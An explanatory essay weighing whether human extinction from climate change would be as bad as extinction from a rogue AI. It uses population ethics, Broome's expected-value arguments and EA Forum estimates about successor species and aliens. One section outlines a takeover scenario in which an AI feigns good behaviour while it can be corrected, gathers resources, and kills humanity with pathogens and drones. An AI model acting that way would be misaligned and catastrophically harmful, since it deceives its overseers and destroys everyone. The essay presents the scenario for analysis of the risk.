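# Would human extinction from climate change be as bad as extinction from rogue AI?

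## The two extinctions and the terms for comparing them

Human extinction is the death of the last member of our species. Writers have taken it seriously since at least the early nineteenth century, when Mary Shelley imagined a plague that leaves one man alive. Most of the causes that worry researchers today are human-made, including nuclear war, engineered pathogens, climate change and artificial intelligence. People less often ask whether the cause matters. In climate extinction, everyone dies as a result of climate change that governments failed to deal with. In AI extinction, a misaligned AI kills everyone. An AI is misaligned, or rogue, if it pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it.

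Both extinctions leave no humans alive, but they differ greatly in how long the dying takes and in what is still running on Earth afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether the deaths are all that makes extinction bad. If they are, these differences might matter little.

### How climate change could kill everyone

People live in almost every climate on Earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. Heat alone could hardly do this, so the climate extinction scenarios in the literature involve chains of events.

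In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) expect the main causes of death to be famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by insects and other animals. Four regions grow 87% of the world's maize, and the yearly chance of production losses above 10% there rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Hunger can then cause weak states to collapse, which can draw their neighbours into war. Kemp and colleagues also worry that a hotter world might cope in stable times but be unable to rebuild after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

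In one scenario that might end in extinction, climate policy collapses and countries burn coal for another century or two. Carbon dioxide passes 1,200 parts per million, nearly three times the recent level, and the low clouds that shade the oceans break up. In some models, this adds 8°C of warming within years to decades, on top of about 5°C already reached. Harvests fail on several continents at once. Two nuclear powers go to war, and smoke from burning cities darkens the sky and ruins the remaining harvests. The survivors have no industry or spare grain, the heat lasts for millennia, and repeated bad seasons kill the last groups.

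This would take at least decades and more likely centuries, though the length of the last stage is guesswork. Much other life would probably outlast us, as animals survived the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period. The *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* recounts that volcanoes released huge amounts of carbon dioxide and other gases at that time, about 90% of marine species died out, and life on land fared little better.

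### Why most analysts think it won't

Projected warming is far below the 13°C in that story. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from November, projects 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. The UN Environment Programme's October figure, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026), is 2.8°C. Warming on this scale would be terrible for poor people in hot countries, and the top of Climate Action Tracker's range passes the 3°C threshold that Kemp and colleagues use for extreme climate change.

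John Halstead's *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), a book-length report written as research for William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, gives the most detailed argument that climate change will not cause human extinction. Halstead argues largely from physical limits. The most plausible direct route to extinction is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds itself until the planet is uninhabitable. Models suggest that this needs at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and there is not enough recoverable fossil fuel to reach that level. Burning all of it would most likely cause 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. The Earth has also been 17°C hotter than now several times without a runaway greenhouse effect killing all life. Halstead built several models of the direct risk of extinction and struggled to get an estimate above 1 in 100,000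 over all time.

The indirect risk, mainly through war between great powers, is harder to estimate. Halstead's best guess is again about 1 in 100,000, this time for existential catastrophe, and he struggles to get the figure above 1 in 1,000. The *Climate change problem profile* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives roughly 1 in 1,000 as its upper guess for climate change's contribution to other existential risks.

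Kemp and colleagues offer no competing estimate. They complain that nobody has done the research needed to produce one. Of 2,143 papers on health and climate, only 189 had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. They also say that the carbon dioxide levels at which the cloud decks might disappear "could be approached by the end of the century", whereas Halstead finds it hard to construct a plausible path to those levels.

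This complaint weakens Halstead's estimate for war more than his estimate for direct extinction. The estimate for direct extinction relies on limits of geology and physics, so a shortage of papers on famine barely affects it. The estimate for war is much less certain, and Halstead acknowledges that many of the considerations have essentially no literature. He also expected climate policy to keep getting stronger, but Climate Action Tracker now describes five years of stalled action, with the United States, Canada and New Zealand rolling policies back. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% by 2035 even if every country keeps them, while the smallest overshoot of the 1.5°C limit still possible would require a 45% cut. Yet the central projection is still 2.7°C, the same as Halstead gave in 2022. The maize figures don't overturn his view of food either.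 Harvests could fail together more often and people could still have more to eat on average than today, which he expects even at 4°C because yields keep growing.

The evidence suggests that climate change will kill a great many people and that a path from there to human extinction is hard to find, though few people have looked for indirect paths.

### How an AI could kill everyone

In the usual AI scenario, the system does not need to hate anyone to cause human extinction. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, more materials and nobody able to switch the system off, a tendency called instrumental convergence. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that a very capable system might therefore treat human oversight as an obstacle and change the Earth's environment on a large scale without caring whether people survive. People could also build a second AI with different goals, so a system that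 expects rivals has a reason to strike first.

In one rogue AI scenario, a company trains a system that is better than any human at planning, persuasion and biology. It behaves well for as long as its makers can correct it. Meanwhile, it gathers money and computing power, and pays laboratories for pieces of work whose purpose they don't understand. Before it attacks, it needs machines that can run its power plants and replace its chips, because no people will be left to do so. It then releases several pathogens that spread for weeks without symptoms. When people begin to die, it cuts off power and food deliveries and sends drones to kill the survivors. The killing takes days or weeks.

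In gentler versions, the system might kill everybody instantly and without warning, or persuade people to stop having children, so that our species would die out over about 120 years.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known odds for both cases, about 1 in 1,000 for climate change over the next century and about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. These are odds of *existential catastrophe*, which includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The 1 in 10 therefore includes outcomes in which people survive but have no say over their future.

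Halstead's newer figures for climate change are lower than Ord's. Estimates for AI have not converged in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, has put the chance of annihilation above 95%. In 2023 many leading technologists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but ÓhÉigeartaigh finds that many research leaders think such an outcome is highly unlikely.

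### How bad, how likely, how urgent, how wrong

People often confuse these questions, and the example of an asteroid helps separate them. A large enough impact could kill everyone, which would be about as *bad* as anything that could happen to us, though nobody would have done anything *wrong*. Such an impact is very *unlikely*. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites odds of 1 in 120,000 that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will strike in the coming century. The threat is also not very *urgent*, since astronomers already track 95% of asteroids that size.

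Halstead's advice on priorities is mostly about urgency. He would put additional money or effort into reducing the risks from AI, engineered viruses or nuclear war before climate change, because the world already spends about a trillion dollars on climate and has neglected the others. He thinks this holds even if only present generations count. Someone could accept all of this and still think that extinction from climate change, if it happened, would be worse than extinction from AI.

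### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres splits extinction into two parts, which is a useful way to assess how bad it would be. *Going Extinct* is the process of dying out, with its deaths and suffering. *Being Extinct* is the lasting state in which no humans exist. The distinction is modeled on the difference between dying and being dead. You can dread the pain of dying and feel nothing about being dead, or dread both.

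Nearly everyone agrees that a catastrophe gets worse as its death toll rises towards 100%, but people disagree about how much worse it becomes when the last person dies.

On an equivalence view, the badness stops growing at the last death. Extinction is bad only because of what happens to people while it takes place, so if everyone freely chose not to have children and the species died out without suffering, nothing bad would have happened. The view equates the badness of extinction with the badness of Going Extinct, so someone who holds it need not think that climate extinction and AI extinction are equally bad. On a further-loss view, the badness jumps at the last death because of all that is lost once nobody is left, which could be future happiness, science and art, or the memory of everyone who came before. A pro-extinctionist thinks that things improve at that point, since a world without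 humans would be better than one with them, even if Going Extinct was terrible. Most pro-extinctionists do not favour killing anybody. David Benatar, the most prominent of them, accepts only an extinction that comes from people ceasing to have children.

Derek Parfit made the classic argument that extinction involves a further loss beyond the deaths themselves. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills 100%. He thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw a much bigger one between the two wars. Survivors of the 99% war could have children, and civilisation might continue for thousands or millions of years, which extinction would rule out. Judged by deaths alone, his ranking looks absurd, since with eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion and the 100% war only 80 million more.

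Whether that settles it depends on whether people who never exist can count as a loss. On the *total view* they can, because one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, no matter who has it. The well-being that the missing generations would have had is therefore part of the loss. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist. The missing generations will never exist, so the step from 99% to 100% of people dying in Parfit's example is bad chiefly for the additional 80 million who die.

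### Broome on the cost of a small chance

In *A Small Chance of Disaster* (2013), the Oxford moral philosopher John Broome examines how this disagreement affects the case against climate change. He begins with expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the badness of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that a small risk of catastrophe should be our main worry about the climate. Broome finds that the deaths alone don't support this claim. The climate change that is likely to happen will kill tens of millions of people, and a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe that kills billions also has an expected toll of tens of millions.

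By what Broome calls a very conservative estimate, extinction within the next few thousand years would prevent tens of trillions of people from ever existing. Even a hundredth of that is hundreds of billions. If it is bad that these people would never exist, that could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

If we replace the 1 in 100 chance with Halstead's much lower figure of 1 in 100,000, the expected deaths fall to about 80,000, which is tiny compared with tens of millions. The expected loss of future lives is still in the hundreds of millions. So Broome's point holds even when the probability is a thousand times lower, as long as a life that never begins counts roughly as much as a death.

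Many people think that creating happy people has no value in itself. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and quotes Jan Narveson's line that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy ...". Many who share this intuition also feel that extinction would be dreadful, and the two views are hard to reconcile.

Broome thinks we must reject neutrality. He compares three worlds. In the first, a man lives to eighty. The second is the same, except that it also contains a woman with an ordinary, decent life. By the intuition, the second world is no worse than the first. In the third, the man dies at sixty, but the woman's life is better by much more than he loses. The second and third worlds contain the same people, and her gain outweighs his loss, so the third is better than the second and should be no worse than the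 first. But the third world differs from the first only in that the man loses twenty years and an extra person exists. The intuition treats the extra person as neutral, so the third world should be worse than the first, unless adding something neutral can somehow cancel out a harm.

A defender of neutrality can reply that the intuition was only ever about duty, meaning that nobody is obliged to have children, and Broome allows that some such version may be right. Even if we give up neutrality, we still have to work out how much a missing life is worth. In *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992), Broome observed that extinction would be an inconceivably bad disaster if total well-being is what matters, but perhaps not very bad if the average is. He has since described us as "radically uncertain" about the value of changes in population. He therefore claims only that extinction *might*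 dominate the cost of climate change.

The same calculation applies to extinction from AI. The same tens of trillions of people would be missing and only the probability would differ, unless a successor made use of the future they would have had. That successor could be another species that evolves on Earth, an alien civilisation or the AI itself, which some authors would even count as "human" in a stretched sense. The comparison therefore depends on what each extinction leaves behind, including in the reachable universe, the part of space that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to.

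| | Climate extinction | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | None | None |
| Other animals | Many species, after heavy losses | Uncertain, and perhaps none |
| A habitable Earth | Probably, though hot for millennia | Only if the AI leaves the surface alone |
| Machines | Idle and decaying | Working, under the AI's control |
| The rest of the reachable universe | Untouched from Earth, unless a new species learns to leave | Open to the AI, if it lasts and expands |

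## The view that the two are about equally bad

The worlds left behind by the two extinctions would differ mostly in what is not human. Those differences don't affect how bad extinction is if it is bad only because of what it does to people, or only because it ends what people make and care about. These two theories disagree sharply about why extinction is bad, but both imply that its cause makes little difference to how bad it is.

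### If only deaths and suffering count

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, explains why equivalence theorists think extinction gets no worse after the last death. They hold that something can be bad only if it harms someone, and after the last death nobody is left for Being Extinct to harm. The people who would have been born later aren't harmed either, because never existing can't harm anyone.

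If extinction is bad only because of the deaths it causes, the two extinctions are equally bad, because each would kill eight billion people. It makes no difference whether active machines or only ruins remain afterwards.

The doubtful step is the claim that something can't be bad if it harms no one. Parfit would have rejected it, and so would anyone who holds the total view, so the argument mostly persuades people who already doubt that the missing generations are a loss. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, which judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She accepts only the pain, death and psychological trauma of existing people as reasons against extinction. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that contractualists can give weight to people who might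 have existed, so anyone who gives them none needs a further argument.

Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, thinks extinction would be literally unimaginably bad, even though the levelling-off argument can make it sound modest. Torres's reasons are that no other catastrophe could have a higher death toll and that our feelings can't keep up with numbers that large. Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about nuclear weapons, made the point about feelings decades earlier. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders (1957) observed that we can repent the murder of one man and may be able to imagine ten, yet killing a hundred thousand causes us no difficulty.

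Torres suggests breaking up a large death toll to make it easier to grasp. A million deaths feels like a statistic, but it starts to register when written as a hundred thousand deaths, plus another hundred thousand, and so on for ten lines. Eight billion deaths would take 80,000 lines, or about 2,000 pages at forty lines a page.

We should be slightly suspicious of the judgment that the two are about equally bad, because we can't picture either extinction. One could involve agony for several hundred million more people than the other, and they would still look equally bad to us.

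### If human projects and memory count

The second argument that the two are about equally bad starts from the opposite claim, that extinction involves a large further loss. Human culture and everything people were in the middle of doing would disappear.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives the best-known account of why we would mind human extinction. In *The Afterlife* (2012), he asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Few people would be indifferent, even though they would already be dead when it happened. Few would decide whether the news was bad only after weighing the lost happiness against the torture and genocide that would also end. Scheffler's explanation is that valuing something comes very close to wanting it to last. We value particular people, and also institutions, practices and ways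 of life, and the asteroid would destroy all of them at once.

Extinction would also make much of what we do now pointless. Scheffler gives the example of cancer research. A cure may be a long way off, and most of its value would come from helping many people over a long time, so a researcher who knew that an asteroid was going to wipe out humanity might well give up. Yet the same researcher works cheerfully knowing that she will die before the cure arrives. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

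An equivalence theorist could answer that the asteroid upsets us because it kills our friends and children early. But nobody has to die early in a second scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which births stop. Scheffler expects "apathy, anomie, and despair" here as well, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Death and the Afterlife*, the book that grew out of the lectures. If he is right, people do mind the end of humanity as such. It doesn't quite follow that the end of humanity is bad apart from their minding it, and an equivalence theorist can count the despair as further suffering among the living.

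Scheffler's account is about keeping what we have. A culture that never changed again could satisfy it, and some philosophers think the account therefore leaves out the most regrettable part of an early extinction. Jonathan Bennett wrote that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because humanity has begun long projects and not completed them. Bennett treated this as a personal preference. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) tries to turn it into a reason others should accept.

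Knutzen's argument depends on a difference between projects that have a goal and projects that don't. The goal of science is the systematic understanding of nature, so we can ask how far along it is. Art arguably has no goal, and Picasso is supposed to have said, after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. It would be good for art to continue, but only a project with a goal, like science, can be unfinished. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts for many lifetimes. If the team wins, the early runners share in the win even if they died long before the finish. If the last runner dies halfway round, the whole team loses, including everyone who ran well.

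Knutzen worries that scientific progress might be pointless if it made no one's life better, just as it would be pointless for people to form a chain of lights across the Earth that would look beautiful from space if nobody was ever there to see it. He replies that understanding nature is valuable in itself and that people can find meaning in contributing to it. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, objects that if a species' history has meaning in the way a single life does, our reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from the ones Knutzen gives. Both doubts concern how much we would lose through extinction, and neither gives us a reason to think it matters whether climate change or AI caused it.

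Anders focused instead on the past. Writing in *Dissent* (1956), he called his contemporaries the first people who were mortal as a group and not only as individuals. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* he added that killing today's humanity would also kill the humanity of the past, because without anyone to remember, "there will be nothing left to remember". Elsewhere he called this a *second death*. On this view, your great-grandmother would die again along with the last person who could have known that she lived. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that many of our forebears gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity, and that extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

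Friendships, jokes, unfinished theories and the memory of the dead would all be lost with the last human, whether climate change or rogue AI caused the extinction. These losses give a stronger reason to call the two extinctions equally bad than the equivalence view does, because they don't depend on how much people suffer as they die.

The view that the two extinctions are about equally bad depends on counting only human losses. A rogue AI that had learned from everything people ever wrote might keep a detailed record of us, whereas after extinction from climate change, abandoned libraries would rot. Someone who counts the AI's record as remembrance is no longer counting only human losses, and is starting to treat the AI as a successor.

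A slow extinction would also be slightly less bad because it would give people more time for unfinished projects such as science. Relativity and quantum mechanics are only about a century old, so science could advance a long way in a few more centuries. But famine and collapsing states would probably end most research long before the last person died.

### Pain, warning and the harm of an instant death

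Anyone who holds that the two extinctions are about equally bad has to consider how people would die as well as how many, and the manner of death can differ greatly between climate change and rogue AI.

Extinction from climate change would be slow and painful almost by definition. Extinction from rogue AI could vary far more, from a few horrible weeks to an instant death that nobody feels or expects.

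The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought that death never harms the person who dies, because there is no moment at which both the person and their death are present. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him has to say that an instant, painless and unexpected extinction would not be bad at all. AI extinction of this kind would then be far less bad than any climate extinction.

Most philosophers who reject this conclusion say that death is bad because of what it takes away, an answer that Thomas Nagel made famous. A woman of thirty who dies in her sleep feels nothing, but she loses perhaps fifty years that she would have been glad to have. Epicureans ask when she suffers this loss, since she hasn't suffered it before she dies and isn't around to suffer it afterwards. One reply is that the loss doesn't have to happen at a particular time, because we are comparing her whole life with the longer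 one she would have had, and the shorter one is worse for her.

This reply is a problem for the levelling-off argument, which closely resembles Epicurus's. Torres argues that nobody is around to suffer from Being Extinct, much as Epicurus argues that nobody is around to suffer from being dead. But if a woman who dies can lose fifty years of life without being there to miss them, the unborn may also be able to lose their whole lives.

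People who think the two extinctions would be about equally bad can defend their view with a distinction from Melinda Roberts. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) separates ordinary losses, such as those of a person hit by a car, from existential losses, which fall on people who never come into existence. On her *loss distinction thesis*, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it does or will exist in that outcome. Suppose a woman dies in her sleep and loses fifty years of life. Her loss counts against that outcome, but the losses of the grandchildren she would have had do not, because they never exist in it.

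Jeff McMahan disagrees, citing Jonathan Glover's case of a pill that would make everyone now alive as happy as possible but infertile. McMahan thinks that taking it would make things worse, even though every existing person would gain. The explanation must then lie with the people who could have had good lives but would never be born. Roberts accepts that these people matter for their own sakes, but denies that every one of their losses matters.

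Her distinction is not arbitrary, since most of us believe that parents must do well by the children they have but were never obliged to have any. The distinction lets an equivalence theorist treat instant extinction as a disaster for eight billion people without conceding any further loss. Epicurus's view is much harder to accept, because it implies that murdering someone painlessly in their sleep doesn't harm them.

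If people lose something by dying, then when they die matters as well as how painful it is. Someone who dies next week loses far more than someone who dies of the same cause in forty years.

Torres also argues that knowing humanity is ending would make people suffer in ways that other disasters don't, a claim called the *no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis*. In ordinary bad times we tell each other that it's not the end of the world, and this helps because it is true. Someone who dies in a war can hope that their children, their town or at least their language will carry on. The last people could not, and Torres expects them to feel hopelessness and panic on top of the hunger and grief. The narrator of Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* suffers largely from being alone. Even the pro-extinctionist David Benatar worries so much about the final generation that he considers allowing a few more births to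 ease the decline.

Scheffler's work suggests how this suffering would come about, since people who see no point in their work, their politics or having children have lost much of what kept them going. Susan Wolf is more hopeful in her reply to Scheffler. She grants that the news would be shattering at first, but sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it" and go on making beautiful things and helping one another. As the review points out, they are partly answering different questions, since Scheffler is predicting how we *would* react and Wolf is considering how we *should*. The amount of suffering depends on how people would react, and most could despair even if Wolf is right about what is reasonable.

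Climate extinction looks worse in the despair it would cause. If a rogue AI killed everyone instantly, there would be no time for despair, and if it used a pathogen that kills within weeks, there would be little. In a climate extinction, people might live for generations knowing that humanity was going to die out, though probably not for the whole decline. For a century or more they could reasonably hope for a recovery, and only the last few generations could be sure there wouldn't be one.

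### A fast and a slow extinction in numbers

Pain and foreknowledge make the slow extinction worse, while lost years of life make the fast one worse. An example shows how much each factor counts under the main views. Its figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not forecasts.

In case A, all eight billion people die within a week. In case B, births fall steadily from 130 million a year to zero over 300 years, and the last people die some decades later. The starting figure is close to the 132 million births that Our World in Data (2023) gives for 2025. Births average 65 million a year over the decline, so about 19.5 billion more people are born than in case A.

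Suppose that people alive today could have expected another 40 good years on average. In case A they lose all 40, and in case B they lose ten to hunger and conflict. Case B is better for them by 30 good years each, or 240 billion in total. Suppose also that each of the extra 20 billion people lives for 50 years, for a total of 1,000 billion years.

Everything now depends on how good those extra years are. Let *q* be the value of one of them, where 1 is as good as an ordinary year today, 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and anything below 0 is worse than not living. On the total view, we simply add everything up:

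advantage of B over A = 240 + 1,000*q* (in billions of good years)

On a person-affecting view like Roberts's, extra happy people don't make an outcome better, so the second term drops out when *q* is zero or more. The term still counts when *q* is negative, because a miserable person exists and their misery is bad for them. Philosophers call this combination the *asymmetry*. On a view centred on suffering, lost good years don't matter, only how much people suffer.

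| Extra lives in case B | Total view | Person-affecting view | Suffering-centred view |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as today (*q* = 1) | B better by 1,240 billion | B better by 240 billion | A better |
| Neutral (*q* = 0) | B better by 240 billion | B better by 240 billion | A better |
| Not worth living (*q* = −0.5) | A better by 260 billion | A better by 260 billion | A better by more |

If the extra lives are worth living, the total and person-affecting views both rank the slow extinction as less bad and differ only about the margin. If the extra lives are bad, the two views give the same result. On both, the slow extinction becomes the worse one when *q* falls below −0.24, the point at which an extra year is about a quarter as bad as an ordinary year is good. So on these figures the slow extinction can be less bad even if the extra lives are somewhat worse than nothing, because people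 alive today gain so much from the delay. A harsher decline would change this quickly. If people alive today lost 35 of their forty years in case B, they would gain only 40 billion years from it, and the threshold would be −0.04.

On the suffering-centred view, the fast extinction is less bad in every row. Case A involves at most a week of terror and sickness, and none if death is instant. In case B, 28 billion people live through hunger, grief and fear over more than 300 years. Even a life that is good on the whole contains some suffering, and on this view its happy years don't make up for that suffering.

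Each of the other two views has a complication. The total view counts 20 billion lives barely worth living as a gain, which many people find hard to accept. Owen Clifton, in a paper presented by Queen's University, points out that on this view a dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia. Roberts's neutrality about extra people holds only if no other available outcome would have been better for those same people. If governments could have dealt with climate change and given them a healthier planet, what they lost counts against case B. But a different climate policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so most of those born into the decline would probably never have existed on the healthier planet.

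These gaps differ greatly in size. Carl Sagan estimated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, 500 trillion more people could live on Earth. The 20 billion extra people in case B are 0.004% of that. On the total view, humanity loses almost the same enormous future in both cases, so the extra 300 years barely matter, at least if nobody else makes use of that future. The person-affecting view doesn't count the loss of people who would never exist. People alive today lose 320 billion good years in case A and 80 billion in case B, so the fast extinction is four times as bad for them. The simple argument for a tie counted only what happens to people, but speed makes the most difference when we count that way.

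Either cause could kill quickly or slowly. An AI could end the species slowly by persuading people to stop having children, and a nuclear war late in a climate collapse could kill most of the remaining people within months.

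## The view that extinction by AI is worse because nobody could take our place

If humanity dies out, somebody else might still make good use of the future we would have had. On the total view, that would make up for much of the loss. The chance of such a successor differs greatly between climate change and rogue AI.

The argument that AI extinction is worse has five steps:

1. Climate extinction probably leaves some life on Earth, and it leaves the rest of the universe alone.
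2. Later species on Earth, or aliens, could then use the energy and matter that we would have used.
3. On average, they would do something worthwhile with it.
4. A misaligned AI that spread through space would take the energy and matter first and do nothing worthwhile with it.
5. So AI extinction loses more.

An equivalence theorist can grant the first four steps and deny the fifth. The argument is aimed at people who already think the missing future is a loss.

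People who hold this view also have to care about a future with no humans in it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves attributes what is special about humans to their intelligence and sentience, the capacity to have experiences. A species that took over from us might have both, so she considers defining existential catastrophe by the fate of "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" instead of humans. She finds even that too narrow, because our descendants could live equally good lives on other planets, and where they live doesn't matter morally in itself.

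By this standard, a civilisation descended from raccoons could replace most of what we would have contributed. Anything particular to humans would still be lost, though that civilisation might find our libraries and build on our physics.

### From threats to humans to threats to everyone

Much of the debate took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. In *X-risks to all life v. to humans*, Robert Harling (2020) argued that researchers wanted to know how likely a catastrophe was to prevent a long and flourishing future, but instead estimated how likely it was to kill all humans. The two probabilities differ if another species could have that future instead.

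Harling compares a pathogen that infects only people with an asteroid 15 kilometres across, which kills every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms. If the pathogen has a 1% chance of ending humanity this century and the asteroid has a 0.01% chance, the pathogen is 100 times as great a risk when counting only humans. If intelligent life then fails to evolve again in 70% of the pathogen cases and 95% of the asteroid cases, the chance of losing the whole future is 0.7% from the pathogen and 0.0095% from the asteroid. By that measure, the pathogen is about 74 times as great a risk.

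Harling invented these percentages to illustrate the method. The same figures show how bad each disaster would be if it happened. The asteroid would be 95/70 times as bad, or about a third worse, although both would leave no humans alive.

Harling then separates threats to humanity's future from threats to the future of all intelligent life that starts on Earth, and notes that some threats could reach further still. He gives climate change as an example of a danger confined to Earth, and unaligned AI as one that might also threaten life on other planets. He also thinks that counting other species could make us more worried about global warming relative to engineered diseases, because warming harms other species as well as people. So extinction from climate change would be worse than extinction from a plague that kills only humans, but less bad than extinction from an AI that spreads beyond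 Earth.

A commenter on his post pointed out that people are unusually hard to kill, because we have food reserves and could get energy from the oceans or grow food without sunlight. An environmental disaster that killed all of us would already have killed an enormous number of other species. A plague that killed us but spared chimpanzees would leave a much better starting point for another species to take our place.

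This weakens the first step of the argument, but it applies less to a climate collapse than to an asteroid, because the few hundred people left at the end of a long collapse, with no spare grain, would be much easier to wipe out than rats or crows.

### Aliens as heirs

Even if intelligent life never evolves on Earth again, aliens might settle the region of space that we would have settled. A forum user called Evira argued that this would make our extinction less harmful, provided that the aliens' values were close enough to ours. A rogue AI would probably keep that region for itself, while a disaster with biotechnology or nanotechnology would more likely leave it free. By the same reasoning, extinction from climate change would be less harmful than extinction from rogue AI, because a hotter Earth would not stop distant aliens from settling the region.

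Evira gives a simplified example. Suppose there is one advanced civilisation for every hundred galaxies, and each can reach its own hundred and those of its neighbours. If an AI takes over the Earth, it can probably take our hundred galaxies too. It turns them into something we have no reason to value, such as paperclips, and keeps the neighbours out. If humanity dies out in some other way, the neighbours can settle our galaxies and use them for something we would have valued.

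Evira's evidence that we would be glad for aliens to take our place is weak. Humans value fun and learning because both helped our ancestors survive, so aliens may have come to value them for the same reason. Evira says only that this "weakly suggests" some overlap between their values and ours.

A commenter made the same point more bluntly under a 2018 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about which AIs would make good successors. The commenter wrote that if valuable alien life could probably exist in the part of space we can affect, an expanding AI with no moral value would be "much worse than blowing ourselves up with nukes". The comparison also applies to climate collapse, since neither it nor a nuclear war would spread beyond Earth.

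This part of the argument works only for places that somebody else would have reached. If no aliens would ever have reached our hundred galaxies, nobody loses anything when an AI fills them with paperclips, and the two extinctions differ only in what happens on Earth.

On the person-affecting view, a raccoon civilisation that never evolves is no loss, for the same reason that our own unborn descendants aren't. But an AI that reached an inhabited planet and killed everyone there would harm beings who exist. Someone who cares only about existing beings could therefore still think extinction by AI is worse, if there is anyone out there to harm.

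### A calculation with three kinds of catastrophe

Nikola's post *Not all x-risk is the same* ("x-risk" means existential risk) puts rough numbers on these ideas. It sorts catastrophes into three classes. *Human-bounded* catastrophes kill all humans but leave at least some life on Earth. *Earth-bounded* ones kill everything on Earth but don't spread beyond it. *Unbounded* ones spread through the universe and remove its potential for anyone else.

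The value of the future is then a rate multiplied by a length of time:

value of the future = value per billion years × billions of years in use

Nikola assumes that the universe will stay usable for another 100 billion years, and sets the value of a human-run universe at 1 unit per billion years. Nikola estimates that other life on Earth would need about half a billion years to become as intelligent as we are, and would then produce 0.7 units per billion years. This estimate is fairly high because these species would have evolved in much the same environment as us and might also come to care about each other's happiness. Aliens would need 50 billion years, which Nikola calls a wild guess, and the estimate for them is only 0.2 units per billion years because we know much less about what they would want.

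- If humans survive: 1 × 100 = 100
- If humans die and other Earth life takes over: 0.7 × 99.5 ≈ 70
- If all Earth life dies and only aliens remain: 0.2 × 50 = 10
- If nobody can take over: 0

Subtracting each from 100 gives losses of 30, 90 and 100. Nikola lists the middle loss as 95, but 100 minus 10 is 90. The error doesn't affect the main conclusion, which compares the first class with the third.

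A climate extinction that spared other species would lose 30 units, and an AI that spread would lose 100, so the AI extinction would be about 3.3 times as bad. If climate change sterilised the Earth, it would lose 90 units, and the AI extinction would be only about 11% worse. The first comparison is more relevant because the physical limits Halstead describes make it much harder for climate change to sterilise the Earth than to damage it. For simplicity, Nikola leaves out the cases in between. For example, if only microbes survived, intelligent life might eventually evolve again, but evolution would be starting almost from the beginning.

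The calculation ignores the deaths of people alive today. It also ignores that a civilisation that starts later has less usable energy and can reach less of the universe, two effects that Nikola mentions but sets aside. Both effects make late successors worth less, so including them would make the two extinctions closer in how bad they are.

### How far one guess moves the result

The ratio of 3.3 depends heavily on the guess that later Earth life would produce 0.7 units per billion years. Here are the results for other guesses, with everything else left as it was:

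| Value of later Earth life (humans = 1) | Loss from climate extinction | Loss from an AI that spreads | AI loss divided by climate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 100 | 9.6 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 150 | 100 | 0.7 |

In the top row, the raccoons that replace us run the universe as well as we would have, so the only loss from climate extinction is a delay of half a billion years. That is a strange result if you think extinction is the worst thing that could happen. In the bottom row, our successors make the universe worse than an empty one, so extinction by AI is better because it prevents them from taking over. Nobody can say with any confidence which row is right.

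The waiting time hardly matters by itself. If other Earth life took ten times as long to evolve intelligence, or five billion years, the loss would rise only from 30 to 33.5, because five billion years is a small part of 100 billion. But a commenter on *Not all x-risk is the same* estimates that the brightening Sun will make the Earth much less habitable in about 500 million years, which is as long as the calculation allows for intelligence to evolve again.

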